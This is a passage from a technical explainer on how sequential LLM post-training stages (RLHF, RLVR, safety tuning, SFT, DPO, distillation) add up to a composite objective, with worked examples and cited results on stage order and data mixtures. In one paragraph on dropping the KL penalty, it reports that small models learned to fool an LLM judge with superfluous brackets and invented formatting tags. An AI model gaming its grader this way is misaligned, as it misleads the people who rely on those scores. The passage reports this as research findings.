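For example, a base model might respond to a question with a wrong guess 70% of the time, the correct answer 20% and a refusal 10%. In the preference stage, annotators like any real attempt, so the guess and the correct answer both get a reward of 1, with $\beta = 0.5$. In the verifiable stage, only the correct answer gets a reward of 1, with $\beta = 0.25$. In the safety stage, only the refusal does, with $\beta = 0.2$.

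| | Guess | Correct answer | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Preference multiplier | 7.39 | 7.39 | 1 |
| Verifiable multiplier | 1 | 54.6 | 1 |
| Safety multiplier | 1 | 1 | 148 |
| Product of the column | 5.17 | 80.7 | 14.8 |
| Final policy | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.15 |

The order of the stages strongly affects the intermediate models but not the final one. The next table gives the shares of guesses, correct answers and refusals after each stage, for two of the six possible orders.

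| Order | After one stage | After two stages | After three stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference, verifiable, safety | 0.77, 0.22, 0.01 | 0.06, 0.94, 0.00 | 0.05, 0.80, 0.15 |
| Safety, preference, verifiable | 0.04, 0.01, 0.94 | 0.24, 0.07, 0.69 | 0.05, 0.80, 0.15 |

The safety stage has the largest of the three weights (5, against 4 and 2), but the final model refuses only 15% of the time. This is because the correct answer earns a total reward of 6 across two stages and was initially twice as likely as a refusal. To tell which stage will dominate, a reviewer therefore needs to know both the $\beta$ values and which answers earn reward in more than one stage.

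The reference model carries the earlier rewards forward. *Residual Policy Gradient* (2025) splits the KL penalty into a bonus of $\beta \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ for each answer and a term that encourages variety. Since $\log \pi_{\text{ref}}$ already contains $r_1/\beta_1$, the second stage in effect maximizes $r_2 + (\beta_2/\beta_1)\,r_1$, along with a bonus for answers that are likely under the base model. In the first order above, the verifiable stage therefore still includes the preference reward at half strength.

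### The choice of reference model

Suppose the safety stage comes last and starts from the model that the other two stages produced, but its KL penalty measures distance from the base model. Its optimum is then the base model's probabilities times the safety multiplier, and the preference and verifiable rewards drop out. This gives probabilities of 0.04 for the guess, 0.01 for the correct answer and 0.94 for the refusal. If the reference were the model after the preference stage, only the verifiable reward would drop out, and the refusal's probability would be 0.69.

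The composite objective thus follows the chain of reference models, which may differ from the chain of starting points. A reviewer can trace the chain of references by looking up the last stage's reference model, then the reference of the stage that produced that model, and so on back to the base model. Reward stages outside this chain are not part of the sum, however much computation they used.

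General descriptions of the method differ on which model serves as the reference. The survey by Liu and colleagues says it is typically the SFT model, *Reinforcement Learning for Hierarchical Reasoning Rewards* (2026) says it is typically the model before post-training, and *Beyond Normalization* (2026) says it is the untrained base model. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that GRPO's original setup used a fixed reference such as the SFT checkpoint, while iterative versions can use the current policy. A technical report that mentions "a KL penalty" without naming the checkpoint therefore leaves the composite objective undetermined.

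Some developers also replace the reference with the current policy periodically within a stage. Each replacement works like the start of a new stage with the same reward. After $k$ such rounds the reward has been added $k$ times, so the optimum is the same as for one stage with a penalty of $\beta/k$. If the reference moves after every update, the reward's total weight keeps growing throughout training, and $\beta$ no longer limits how far the model ends up from its starting point.

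Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tested this equivalence on a 1-billion-parameter model that summarizes forum posts. They compared a fixed reference at $\beta = 0.06$ with a reference reset every 200 steps at $\beta = 0.3$, which should match after five rounds. The reward model scored the two runs roughly equally, but a stronger reward model, which stood in for human judgment, scored the summaries from the run with resets much higher. With $\beta$ tuned for each method, the win rate against the reference summaries was 78.1% with resets and 62.2% without. The two methods performed about equally on a different, 1.5-billion-parameter model. Ackermann and colleagues attribute the difference to the path of training, because resets seem to lead to regions where the reward model is more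 accurate.

The two runs are a useful test case for composite objectives because theirs were practically the same. The formula was quite good at predicting the score that both runs were optimizing, but it could not predict the quality that the score was supposed to measure, which is usually what a reviewer wants to know.

### Implicit reward and DPO

The closed form also works backwards. Solving it for the reward gives

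$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

The first term on the right is the implicit reward. For any policy and any reference that never assigns a probability of zero, it is the reward for which that policy would be optimal. The second term is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it doesn't affect comparisons between answers.

DPO relies on this. The Bradley–Terry model depends only on the difference between two rewards, and the unknown $\beta \log Z(x)$ cancels in that difference. This leaves the expression inside the DPO loss, so the policy replaces the reward model. In the president example, the implicit rewards are 0.59 and −0.41, each below the true reward by $\beta \log Z$, which is 0.41. A DPO stage that reaches its optimum can therefore be included in the sum over stages like any other, even though no one wrote its reward down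 as a function. By the same logic, the ratio between the finished model and the base model would give the summed reward of all the stages.

For agents that act in many steps, *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) proves that the log-ratio at each step recovers the *advantage*, which is how much better an action is than what the optimal policy could expect at that point. An action can have a high advantage without earning any reward if it makes a later reward more likely.

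An implicit reward always exists, which limits what we can conclude from it. Even a model that training damaged at random has an implicit reward relative to its earlier version, and the damage is optimal under that reward.

### Supervised fine-tuning as a reward

SFT has no reward and no reference model. Fan splits its loss for a given prompt into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(y)\big] = H(q) + \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$$

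Here $q$ is the distribution the example answers come from, and $H(q)$ is its entropy, which training cannot change. The loss is smallest when $\pi_\theta = q$. The earlier policy does not appear in the loss, so SFT that converges replaces that policy entirely on the prompts it covers.

It is still possible to write the stage as a reward. If $\pi_{\text{prev}}$ is the policy before SFT, set

$$r_{\text{SFT}}(y) = \beta\log\frac{q(y)}{\pi_{\text{prev}}(y)}$$

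With $\pi_{\text{prev}}$ as the reference, the closed form then gives $\pi_{\text{prev}} \times q/\pi_{\text{prev}} = q$. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) describes a reward of this type as a log-density correction. The reward is positive for answers the earlier model gives too rarely and negative for those it gives too often.

Such a reward is a different function after each training history. Suppose 10% of the example answers to the question above are guesses, 60% are correct and 30% are refusals. With $\beta = 1$, the implicit rewards are as follows.

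| Policy before SFT | Guess | Correct answer | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | −1.95 | +1.10 | +1.10 |
| Model after the three reward stages | +0.67 | −0.29 | +0.71 |

The same data reward the correct answer when SFT comes first and penalize it when SFT comes last, because the model after the three reward stages was already correct 80% of the time. If SFT comes last, the final policy is 0.10, 0.60 and 0.30, and the three rewards have no effect on it. If SFT comes first, the final policy is 0.003, 0.84 and 0.15. Order is therefore irrelevant only among KL-penalized stages. When a pipeline has a converged SFT stage in the middle, the composite objective for the prompts that stage covers begins there, with $q$ in place of the base model.

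Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Reward as the Bridge*, connect SFT to implicit rewards by a different route. They start with the objective of matching the example answers under a KL penalty, and show that it becomes the ordinary SFT loss when the match is measured by total variation distance. The penalty then has no effect on the updates, so nothing keeps the policy near its starting point. To compensate, they lowered the learning rate, which raised win rates on instruction-following tests by up to 6 percentage points.

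Developers rarely train SFT to convergence. Muse Glimmer's developers went through each dataset about once. Full convergence would often be undesirable, because many prompts have only one example answer, and a model that matched the data exactly would repeat that answer word for word. In practice, an SFT stage produces a policy somewhere between the old policy and the new data, and the formula gives only those two endpoints.

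### When a stage stops short of its optimum

Wang, Zhang and colleagues found that policies responded to edits of the reward model about a quarter as strongly as the optimum implies, so convergence is a doubtful assumption even for a single stage. Jia and colleagues add some evidence from training an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics with sharpness factors of 5,000, 2,000 and 200. Even the lowest factor multiplies the odds of a correct answer by $e^{200}$, so at the optimum all three runs would solve practically every training problem. In practice, runs with larger factors levelled off earlier, and runs with smaller factors ended with lower accuracy on test problems. The comparison does not isolate the factor as the cause, but it suggests that in this range $\beta$ and the reward scale affect the course of training more than its theoretical end point.

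Stopping early also makes the starting point matter again. If the safety stage measures distance from the base model, the effect of the preference and verifiable rewards would fade gradually during the stage, and a short stage might leave most of it in place.

A network may also be unable to represent the optimum. Since $J$ equals a constant minus $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi^*)$, training then favours the available policy with the smallest divergence from $\pi^*$, which can still look quite different from $\pi^*$. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) gives a toy example with three correct outputs and two wrong ones. One policy is correct 93% of the time and keeps the base model's proportions among the correct outputs. Another is correct 98% of the time but gives the same output 88% of the time. Once $\beta$ falls below about 0.06, the objective ranks the repetitive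 policy higher, although the optimum, like the first policy, keeps the base model's proportions.

### When stages have different prompts or changing weights

The closed form applies to each prompt separately, with its own $Z(x)$. The sum for a prompt includes a stage's reward only if that stage trained on the prompt. Real stages share very few prompts, because verifiable rewards need problems with known solutions, while preference data come mostly from everyday requests and safety data mostly from harmful ones. If the question in the example were missing from the safety stage, the formula would give a refusal rate of 0.1% instead of 15%.

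The real figure would probably lie somewhere in between. All prompts share the same parameters, so a model that learns to refuse some questions will also refuse similar ones. The formula treats the network as a lookup table with a separate entry for each prompt, so it cannot predict how far the effect of a reward spreads. Most prompts that users send appear in no training stage, and for these the formula wrongly predicts the base model's behaviour.

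Rewards also add up only if each stage's weight is a constant. Some objectives don't have constant weights. In *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026), the goal is that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds, and the optimum has the usual form, but with a different penalty for each prompt:

$$\beta_{\text{eff}}(x) = \frac{\beta}{k\,(1-p^*(x))^{k-1}}$$

where $p^*(x)$ is the success rate of the optimal policy itself. That rate depends on the reference, and therefore on the earlier stages. If the verifiable stage in the example used this goal with $k = 4$ and $\beta = 0.25$, its weight would be about 1.6 if it came first and 2.5 if it came after the other two. The order of the stages then affects the result, even if every stage converges.

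Similarly, a reviewer cannot determine from the configuration file how much weight GRPO gives a question, because that weight depends on the model's success rate, which changes during training.

### When developers drop the KL penalty

Everything so far requires $\beta$ to be above zero, but many recent recipes for RLVR have no KL penalty. Ackermann and colleagues report that the developers of GLM-4.5 and Olmo, both from 2025, dropped it, while Kimi's developers kept it to stabilize training. *Learn from the Gap* (2026) says many recent works omit the penalty because they use clipping. Clipping limits how much a single update can gain by moving away from the policy just before it, but it does not tie the model to any fixed reference. The developers of *Aryabhata 2* (2026), a model for science and mathematics problems, removed the penalty because the policy and the reference model together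 did not fit into the memory of their two processors.

In the formula, removing the penalty makes the weight $1/\beta$ infinite. If the verifiable stage in the example had no penalty and converged, the correct answer's probability would reach 100%. A later safety stage would multiply the refusal's probability by 148, but that probability would already be zero and would stay there. If the safety stage also had no penalty, the model might always refuse, or it might never sample a refusal to learn from, depending on how close to zero the probability of refusing had come.

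When $\beta$ is zero, the objective also stops determining which of the correct answers the model gives. Dymetman shows that as $\beta$ shrinks towards zero, the optimum approaches the base model restricted to correct answers, with their relative frequencies unchanged, so the earlier stages still determine how often the model gives each one. At exactly zero, infinitely many policies are optimal, from one that keeps those frequencies to one that repeats a single solution. The starting point and the details of the algorithm determine which one the model reaches, and neither appears in a composite objective.

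Whether this affects test scores depends on the reward. When Jia and colleagues removed the penalty from an 8-billion-parameter model's mathematics training, the average score barely changed, from 59.9% to 60.3%. Ackermann and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on grade-school maths with a rule-based check, and accuracy was 72.9% with the penalty and 72.4% without it. But when another language model judged the answers, accuracy was 55.5% with the penalty and 1.9% without it, far below the 37.5% the model scored before training. Smaller models trained in the same way had learned to fool the judge with superfluous brackets and invented formatting tags. The penalty can also matter with an automatic check. In small-scale experiments in *Target Policy Optimization*, GRPO collapsed without it when the only reward came at the end of a long sequence.

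## Changing the loss and changing the order of stages

Suppose a model has a single parameter that starts at 0.5. Stage A pulls it towards 0, stage B pulls it towards 1, and each stage closes 80% of the gap to its target. If A comes first, the parameter moves from 0.5 to 0.1 and then to 0.82. If B comes first, it moves to 0.9 and then to 0.18. The losses and the amount of training are the same in both cases.

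Both results are weighted averages of the two targets and the starting point:

$$\theta_{\text{final}} = 0.80\,\theta_{\text{last}} + 0.16\,\theta_{\text{first}} + 0.04\,\theta_{\text{start}}$$

Here $\theta_{\text{last}}$ and $\theta_{\text{first}}$ are the targets of the last and the first stage. The last stage counts five times as much as the first, although neither loss contains an explicit weight. With A first, the result of 0.82 is also the minimum of $0.80(\theta-1)^2 + 0.16\,\theta^2 + 0.04(\theta-0.5)^2$. This toy sequence therefore has a composite objective, and the order of the stages determines its weights. A developer could also get the result of the reverse order by keeping A first and letting B close only 9% of its gap.

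If the last stage closes 80% of its gap, everything before it shares the remaining 20%, however long the earlier stages ran. That limit would also apply to safety data placed early in the sequence. Order matters less when stages are short. If each stage closes only 20% of its gap, the two orders end at 0.52 and 0.48.

Order doesn't matter in the additive formula for KL-penalized stages because each stage's penalty carries the earlier rewards forward. In the toy example, only the starting point carries over, so the example is closer to SFT or to reinforcement learning without a penalty.

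### Why one weight per stage is not enough

The share of the gap that a stage closes depends on the shape of its loss. On the loss $\tfrac{k}{2}(\theta - \text{target})^2$, gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ leaves a fraction $(1-\eta k)^n$ of the gap after $n$ steps. The curvature $k$ is large if the loss rises steeply on either side of its minimum. In a network with billions of parameters, the loss can be steep in some directions and almost flat in others.

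Problems can arise with only two parameters. Suppose both start at 0.5, A pulls both towards 0, and B pulls both towards 1. A closes 80% of the gap to 0 for the first parameter and 20% for the second. B closes 20% of the gap to 1 for the first parameter and 80% for the second.

| Order | First parameter | Second parameter |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 0.28 | 0.88 |
| B, then A | 0.12 | 0.72 |

When A comes first, its target has a weight of 0.64 for the first parameter and 0.04 for the second, so no single number describes how much stage A counts. In a real network, the steep directions of the two losses may not line up, which leaves no common set of directions to assign weights to. The curvature also changes as training changes the parameters. A reviewer can use the arithmetic to judge which stage probably dominates, but not to calculate a weight for a formula.

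### Overwriting

The simplest way order can matter is for a later stage to undo an earlier one. In *ACLArena*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a base model in four stages and tested all four skills after each stage. The table gives their scores in percent.

| After the stage for | Competition maths | Search questions | Retail tasks | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (base model) | 6.5 | 13.3 | 3.5 | 46.0 |
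| Maths | 25.8 | 22.0 | 2.3 | 43.3 |
| Search | 23.3 | 45.2 | 2.0 | 39.8 |
| Retail | 6.0 | 14.6 | 34.0 | 41.3 |
| Instructions | 10.2 | 33.5 | 29.6 | 84.8 |

The retail stage removed the whole gain in maths and almost all of the gain in search, as we would expect from the arithmetic. The last row is harder to explain, because the search score more than doubled even though the instruction stage did not train the model to search. The skill had probably survived in the parameters while the retail stage kept the model from using it. An earlier stage can therefore still have some influence even if its skill seems to be gone at one checkpoint. All the runs used the same order, so we can't tell from them what a different one would have done.

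Fu, Chen and colleagues (2025) swapped the order of the stages in *SRFT*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter maths model, and averaged its accuracy over five maths benchmarks.

| Training | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 34.0 |
| SFT only | 47.3 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 49.4 |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning | 52.5 |
| Reinforcement learning, then SFT | 37.4 |
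| The same, with a KL penalty during SFT | 38.3 |

The wrong order lowered the score by 15.1 points. Overwriting alone cannot explain this, because a model whose reinforcement learning had been erased should score about 47.3, the result of SFT alone, and this model scored ten points less. Fu and colleagues think that reinforcement learning had reduced the model's plasticity, its capacity to learn from further training. The model's outputs had become nearly deterministic. When SFT began, their entropy (a measure of how spread out the probabilities are) jumped and accuracy fell sharply. The entropy levelled off after about 90 steps.

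They also found that SFT shifted token probabilities throughout an answer, while reinforcement learning shifted them for only a small subset of tokens. That would make SFT the more destructive of the two when it comes last.

However, the 15 points may overstate the effect of order. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (Limozin, Durech and colleagues, 2026) points out that SRFT's SFT baseline used a learning rate ten times lower than comparable work. Better settings raised an SFT-only model's average over six benchmarks from 48.3 to 53.8. If the SFT stage after reinforcement learning used the same low rate, it may have ended after disrupting the old skill but before teaching the new one.

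Limozin and colleagues did not rerun the reverse order, in which reinforcement learning comes before SFT. In their runs on six maths benchmarks, SFT alone scored 52.2 and SFT followed by reinforcement learning scored 57.0. If a well-tuned SFT stage fully overwrote the reinforcement learning before it, the reverse order would score about 5 points lower than SFT followed by reinforcement learning.

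*Understanding the Synergy Between SFT, RLVR, and OPD in LLM Post-Training* (Acikgoz, Li and colleagues, September 2026) contains a cleaner case of overwriting. The 4-billion-parameter student started at 18.9% accuracy on maths and science problems, and RLVR raised this to 38.5%. On-policy distillation from a 14-billion-parameter teacher, which scored 42.1%, then lowered it to 28.4%. A student that skipped RLVR reached 29.2% with the same distillation, so almost nothing remained of the gain from RLVR.

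During the distillation stage, the loss kept improving as the student's token probabilities got closer to the teacher's, but the student's accuracy fell. With distillation first and RLVR second, the student's final accuracy was between 38.5% and 43.1%, depending on when distillation stopped. Swapping the order also changed which problems each method trained on, because the first stage always used one set of problems and the last stage another.

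Some worsening of the earlier objective is unavoidable. In *On the Non-decoupling of Supervised Fine-tuning and Reinforcement Learning in Post-training*, Niu, Bai and colleagues (2026) proved that if SFT has matched its data exactly, KL-penalized reinforcement learning can't lower the SFT loss, and will raise it if it changes the policy at all. For the earlier SFT data, with 10% guesses, 60% correct answers and 30% refusals, giving correct answers a reward of 1 with $\beta = 0.25$ raises the SFT loss from 0.90 to 2.00 and the share of correct answers from 60% to 99%.

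In this example the rise in the SFT loss is hardly a defect. We also learn little from the theorem about the order of stages, because any change to a model at the exact minimum of a loss can only make that loss worse. Training on both objectives at once would raise the SFT loss above its minimum too.

### What a later stage can sample

Reinforcement learning changes the probabilities of answers the model itself produces, so the earlier stages determine what there is to reinforce. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, describes the typical failure, in which a model cannot yet produce a well-formed attempt at a task, so every rollout gets about the same score, usually zero. Under GRPO, a group of equal scores contributes nothing to learning.

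With eight rollouts per problem, a model that succeeds 0.1% of the time produces at least one correct answer in 0.8% of groups. That share rises to 15% at a 2% success rate and 80% at an 18% success rate. The guide's remedy is to run SFT and preference tuning first, rather than look for a better reward or a bigger model.

The additive formula multiplies the probability of a correct answer by the same factor however rare that answer is, but a real training run cannot reinforce an answer it never samples.

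The effect was large for Llama-3.1-8B, a general-purpose model with little mathematical reasoning in its pretraining data. Limozin and colleagues found that after SFT, the model began reinforcement learning with about 60% of the possible training reward. With two methods that combine SFT and reinforcement learning from the outset, it started near zero and never exceeded 30% in 500 steps.

A separate SFT stage is not always necessary. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens and applied reinforcement learning directly to intermediate checkpoints. At the checkpoint saved after 4 billion tokens, reinforcement learning raised first-try accuracy on grade-school maths from about 2% to about 18%. Some random seeds failed to improve at these early checkpoints, and the 18% comes from runs that did improve.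 The pretraining data were 20% mathematics, so the model had seen more relevant text than most base models of its size.

### Lost diversity and misleading scores

A stage can raise a model's score and still leave the next stage less room to improve it. Suppose two models each solve 50% of problems on the first try. The first always solves the same half and never solves the rest, while the second solves every problem half of the time. Reinforcement learning can probably improve only the second, because the first never produces a correct answer to the problems it fails.

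The usual way to tell such models apart is pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ answers is correct. Pass@64 would be 50% for the first model and almost 100% for the second.

The score after SFT had been a poor predictor of the result after reinforcement learning, so Kang and colleagues tested whether pass@64 predicts it better. They varied the SFT stage, ran reinforcement learning on each resulting model, and measured the correlation between the predicted and final rankings, where 1 would mean a perfect prediction.

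| Model | What varied in SFT | Rank correlation, first-try accuracy | Rank correlation, pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | Number of examples and passes | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| Mistral-NeMo-12B | Number of examples and passes | 0.78 | 0.92 |
| Llama3-8B | Choice of examples | 0.69 | 0.94 |
| Mistral-NeMo-12B | Choice of examples | 0.70 | 0.98 |

The loss on held-out SFT examples predicted about as well when only the number of examples and passes varied, with correlations of 0.94 and 0.90. When models trained on the same data too many times, this loss rose while their benchmark scores were still improving. The loss doesn't help in choosing between datasets, because it then also depends on how much each dataset differs from the held-out examples.

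Training on the shortest worked solutions raised scores quickly during SFT, but the models then gained much less from reinforcement learning and finished with lower scores than models trained on a random selection. For Qwen3-4B, some SFT stages raised the score substantially but still led to a worse final model than reinforcement learning without SFT.

Even first-try accuracy had a correlation of about 0.7 with the final result, so a high score is not a bad sign in itself. Acikgoz and colleagues found that the distillation checkpoint with the highest accuracy was also the best starting point for RLVR. RLVR from that checkpoint reached 43.1%, compared with 38.5% to 40.8% from later checkpoints, whose accuracy had already declined.

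They also found that entropy is a poor measure of the diversity that matters for RLVR. Models prepared by SFT and by distillation had similar entropy, but the distilled models gained much more from RLVR.

Diversity also depends on how the stages are combined. When Bansal and colleagues ran reinforcement learning after SFT, pass@1 rose and pass@32 fell slightly. When they ran it directly on the same pretraining checkpoint, both rose. They argue that SFT had already shown the model solutions to the same questions, so reinforcement learning refined those instead of finding others. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) sensibly concludes that one cannot describe what reinforcement learning does without describing the model it starts from. The same reward in two technical reports may therefore have had different effects.

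### Training on both losses at once

Developers could avoid the problem of order by training on both losses together. Fernando, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning and Preference Learning*, compared the two approaches for SFT and DPO. They measured how far a model falls short of the best compromise, the minimum of

$$\lambda L_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) + (1-\lambda) L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta)$$

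for a chosen $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. Their analysis covers a simplified model in which the parameters affect each answer's score linearly, which makes both losses convex. They proved that for some datasets, training on one loss and then the other leaves a gap that does not shrink to zero, however long the stages last and whatever the value of $\lambda$. If training instead picks one of the two losses at random at each step, using DPO with probability $\lambda$, the gap shrinks towards zero for any dataset. The negative result shows only that bad datasets exist, not that typical ones are bad.

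Their experiments suggest that the problem occurs in practice. A 1-billion-parameter model trained with DPO and then SFT ended up biased towards the SFT objective, even with a DPO stage five times as long. This fits the limit in the toy example, where more training in the first stage cannot make up for a strong last stage. For Llama3-8B, a judge model preferred the sequentially trained model's answers to the baseline answers 57% to 66% of the time, compared with 82% to 88% for the three joint methods. Scores on a broad knowledge test differed by only about 3 points.

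Researchers then applied the idea to SFT and reinforcement learning, and several reported that joint training beat the usual sequence. Limozin and colleagues re-examined five of these joint methods and traced much of the advantage to weak SFT baselines. After they corrected the SFT stage, the usual sequence averaged 57.0 on maths, compared with the 53.2 reported for SRFT, the best joint method. SRFT was still ahead on three tests outside maths, with 62.5 against 59.9.

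Apart from SRFT's low learning rate, the main causes were two software bugs. One was in DeepSpeed, a widely used training library, where an optimizer that should have combined the gradients of several small batches received only those of the first. The other bug averaged the loss within each small batch and then averaged those averages, so each token in a batch with 100 answer tokens counted nine times as much as each token in a batch with 900. Fixing both bugs raised the SFT average from 48.3 to 54.0. The written loss formula did not change, so a reviewer who read only the formula would have missed the difference.

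These corrections concern SFT and RLVR on mathematics, so they do not settle the matter for preference data. They also leave open whether joint training would help after a proper SFT stage. Limozin and colleagues note that none of the five methods tried this. Bansal and colleagues tested another combination, averaging an SFT update and a reinforcement learning update at every step. It gave the best pass@32 of all their recipes with one worked solution per problem, but a lower pass@1 than SFT or reinforcement learning alone.

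### Changing the loss from the same checkpoint

Replacing one loss with another usually changes more than the loss. In *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write the SFT gradient as a reinforcement learning gradient with an unusual reward:

$$r(x,y) = \frac{\mathbf{1}\{y = y_{\text{example}}\}}{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}$$

SFT implicitly rewards an answer only if it matches the example exactly. The reward is the inverse of the probability the model gave that answer, so it is 2 at a probability of 50% and 100 at 1%. Switching to RLVR removes this bonus for unlikely answers and rewards any correct answer instead of one particular text. In practice, the model also learns from its own attempts instead of from someone else's solutions.

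*RL Excursions during Pre-Training* compares reinforcement learning with SFT under fairly controlled conditions. Bansal and colleagues started from each pretraining checkpoint and ran reinforcement learning, SFT, and SFT followed by reinforcement learning, all to convergence on the same questions. From 10 billion pretraining tokens onwards, reinforcement learning alone beat SFT on pass@1 for grade-school maths and matched SFT followed by reinforcement learning. The SFT data had one worked solution per problem.

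With all the available solutions, about 23 per problem, SFT alone instead beat both reinforcement learning and the two-stage sequence on pass@8 and pass@32. Reinforcement learning also did worse than SFT on competition problems until the researchers added 10 billion tokens of mathematics and reasoning text to pretraining. Enlarging the model to 4 billion parameters did not increase the gain from reinforcement learning. Which loss works better therefore depends heavily on the data in that stage and the stages before it.

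The two losses also had different side effects, which maths scores alone would not show. SFT lowered the average score on six benchmarks outside mathematics by 4 to 8 points, while reinforcement learning left it almost unchanged.

Acikgoz and colleagues changed the loss of an earlier stage and kept RLVR as the last stage. They first trained the student with either SFT on the teacher's correct solutions or on-policy distillation from the same teacher. The two groups began RLVR with similar accuracy. After 260 steps, the SFT group reached 33.4% to 36.8% accuracy and the distillation group reached 38.5% to 43.1%.

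### Comparing the sizes of the effects

Only SRFT and the study by Acikgoz and colleagues changed both the loss and the order for the same model.

| Study | Change | Accuracy (%) | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fu and colleagues | Loss: reinforcement learning instead of SFT, one stage | 49.4 against 47.3 | 2.1 |
| Fu and colleagues | Order: SFT first instead of last | 52.5 against 37.4 | 15.1 |
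| Acikgoz and colleagues | Loss: distillation instead of SFT, before RLVR | 38.5–43.1 against 33.4–36.8 | 1.7 to 9.7 |
| Acikgoz and colleagues | Order: distillation before RLVR instead of after | 38.5–43.1 against 28.4 | 10.1 to 14.7 |

In both studies, the order of stages mattered more than the loss, but the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain. In tests by Limozin and colleagues, better SFT settings added 5.5 points, more than the 2.1-point difference between the two losses in SRFT.

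A well-tuned SFT stage could therefore change which loss performs better, and it might shrink the effect of order to about 5 points.

The distillation result also depends on the teacher. When Acikgoz and colleagues first trained the teacher with RLVR, its accuracy rose from 42% to about 57%, and distillation brought an otherwise untrained student to 42.2%, compared with 29.2% with the original teacher. So the drop from 38.5% to 28.4% will not necessarily occur in pipelines such as Solar Open 2, where the student learns from specialists after its own reinforcement learning.

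The other experiments do not allow the same comparison. Fernando and colleagues compared sequential with joint training and measured win rates, which are not on the same scale as accuracy. Bansal and colleagues never ran SFT after reinforcement learning. Nearly all the evidence comes from mathematics and from models of at most 12 billion parameters, so we can infer little from it about how order affects refusals, honesty or tone. A developer could test these effects on a small model by training with two losses in both orders, with separately tuned settings, and measuring those traits after each run.

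## Data mixture weights and stage budgets as terms of the objective

A developer can change the objective of a stage without editing its loss, by changing how much of each kind of data the stage contains. Chen, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining*, describe a data mixture as a weighted sum of sources. If $P_i$ is the distribution of texts in source $i$ and $w_i$ is its mixture weight, the model trains on texts from $P_w = \sum_i w_i P_i$. The expected loss then splits into one term per source:

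$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim P_w}\big[\ell(x;\theta)\big] = \sum_x \sum_i w_i P_i(x)\,\ell(x;\theta) = \sum_i w_i\, L_i(\theta)$$

Here $\ell(x;\theta)$ is the loss on one text $x$, and $L_i$ is the average loss on source $i$. A mixture weight is therefore a loss coefficient, even if no such coefficient appears in the training code. The share of safety data in a stage is also a loss coefficient.

Suppose an SFT stage has two sources of example answers. In source A, 90% of the answers contain a bulleted list, and in source B 20% do. The prompts look alike, so the model has to settle on one probability $p$ of writing a list. If source A has share $w$, the loss is

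$$L(p) = w\big[-0.9\log p - 0.1\log(1-p)\big] + (1-w)\big[-0.2\log p - 0.8\log(1-p)\big]$$

which is smallest at $p = 0.9w + 0.2(1-w)$. With equal shares, the best model writes lists 55% of the time. If source A supplies 80% of the data, the figure is 76%, although the loss on each answer has the same formula as before. Keeping the shares equal and multiplying the loss on source A by four would also give 76%.

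The optimum depends on the shares because the two sources contain different kinds of responses to the same prompts. If source A had only coding questions and source B only casual ones, a flexible enough model would write lists for 90% of the coding questions and 20% of the casual ones, whatever the shares. The shares would then matter only if training stopped early or the network was too small to fit both sources, both of which are common in pretraining.

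### Sampling a source more often or weighting its loss

A data source's coefficient can be set by changing how often the source is sampled or by multiplying its loss. Both methods have the same optimum, and *Upsample or Upweight?* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2024) proves that they are equivalent if every update uses all the data. But real updates use small batches, and multiplying the loss makes the gradient vary more from batch to batch than sampling does.

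If a source makes up 1% of the data and a developer wants it to count for half, the developer can either draw half of every batch from it, or keep drawing it 1% of the time, multiply its loss by 50 and roughly halve the loss on everything else. With the second method, the rare examples produce very large gradients. If the gradients of single examples are otherwise about equally large, their mean square is about 25 times higher than with the first method.

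Li and colleagues trained translation models on 56 million English–Czech sentence pairs and 600,000 English–Romanian pairs. The variance in gradient size between batches was 0.62 with sampling and 2.25 with loss weights, and the model learned faster with sampling. Both methods reached the same loss given enough training. In runs that paired Romanian with French, however, heavy oversampling made the model overfit the Romanian data before it had finished learning French.

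A source's coefficient in the objective is its share of the data multiplied by any weight on its loss, so a reviewer needs to see both numbers. *Beyond Data Schedule* (2026) describes experiments with a fixed 7:1 mixture of knowledge and mathematics text, in which changing only the loss weights traded scores on a knowledge test against scores on a maths test. Doubling the weight on mathematics in such a mixture gives coefficients of 7 to 2, while a table of the data would still list 7 to 1. *AutoMixAlign* (2025) describes a preference optimization method whose weights can serve as either loss coefficients or sampling probabilities. Sampling takes less computation when the weights are uneven, because a source with a tiny loss coefficient takes as much computation as any other.

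### From the stated share to the effective weight

Even without explicit loss weights, a source's effective weight can be far from its stated share, partly because sources differ in how many tokens they contribute to the loss. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng et al., 2026) describes in unusual detail how Amazon trained a model of that name from a public base model with 106 billion parameters. Its SFT data contain 9.01 million examples and 44.5 billion tokens. The loss excludes system messages, user turns and tool outputs, which leaves 27.0 billion trained tokens, or 60.8%. The last column below gives the average number of trained tokens per example in each category.

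| Category | Share of examples | Share of trained tokens | Trained tokens per example |
|---|---|---|---|
| General agent | 39.6% | 14.2% | 1,100 |
| General chat | 17.7% | 12.2% | 2,100 |
| Science and engineering | 15.1% | 8.8% | 1,700 |
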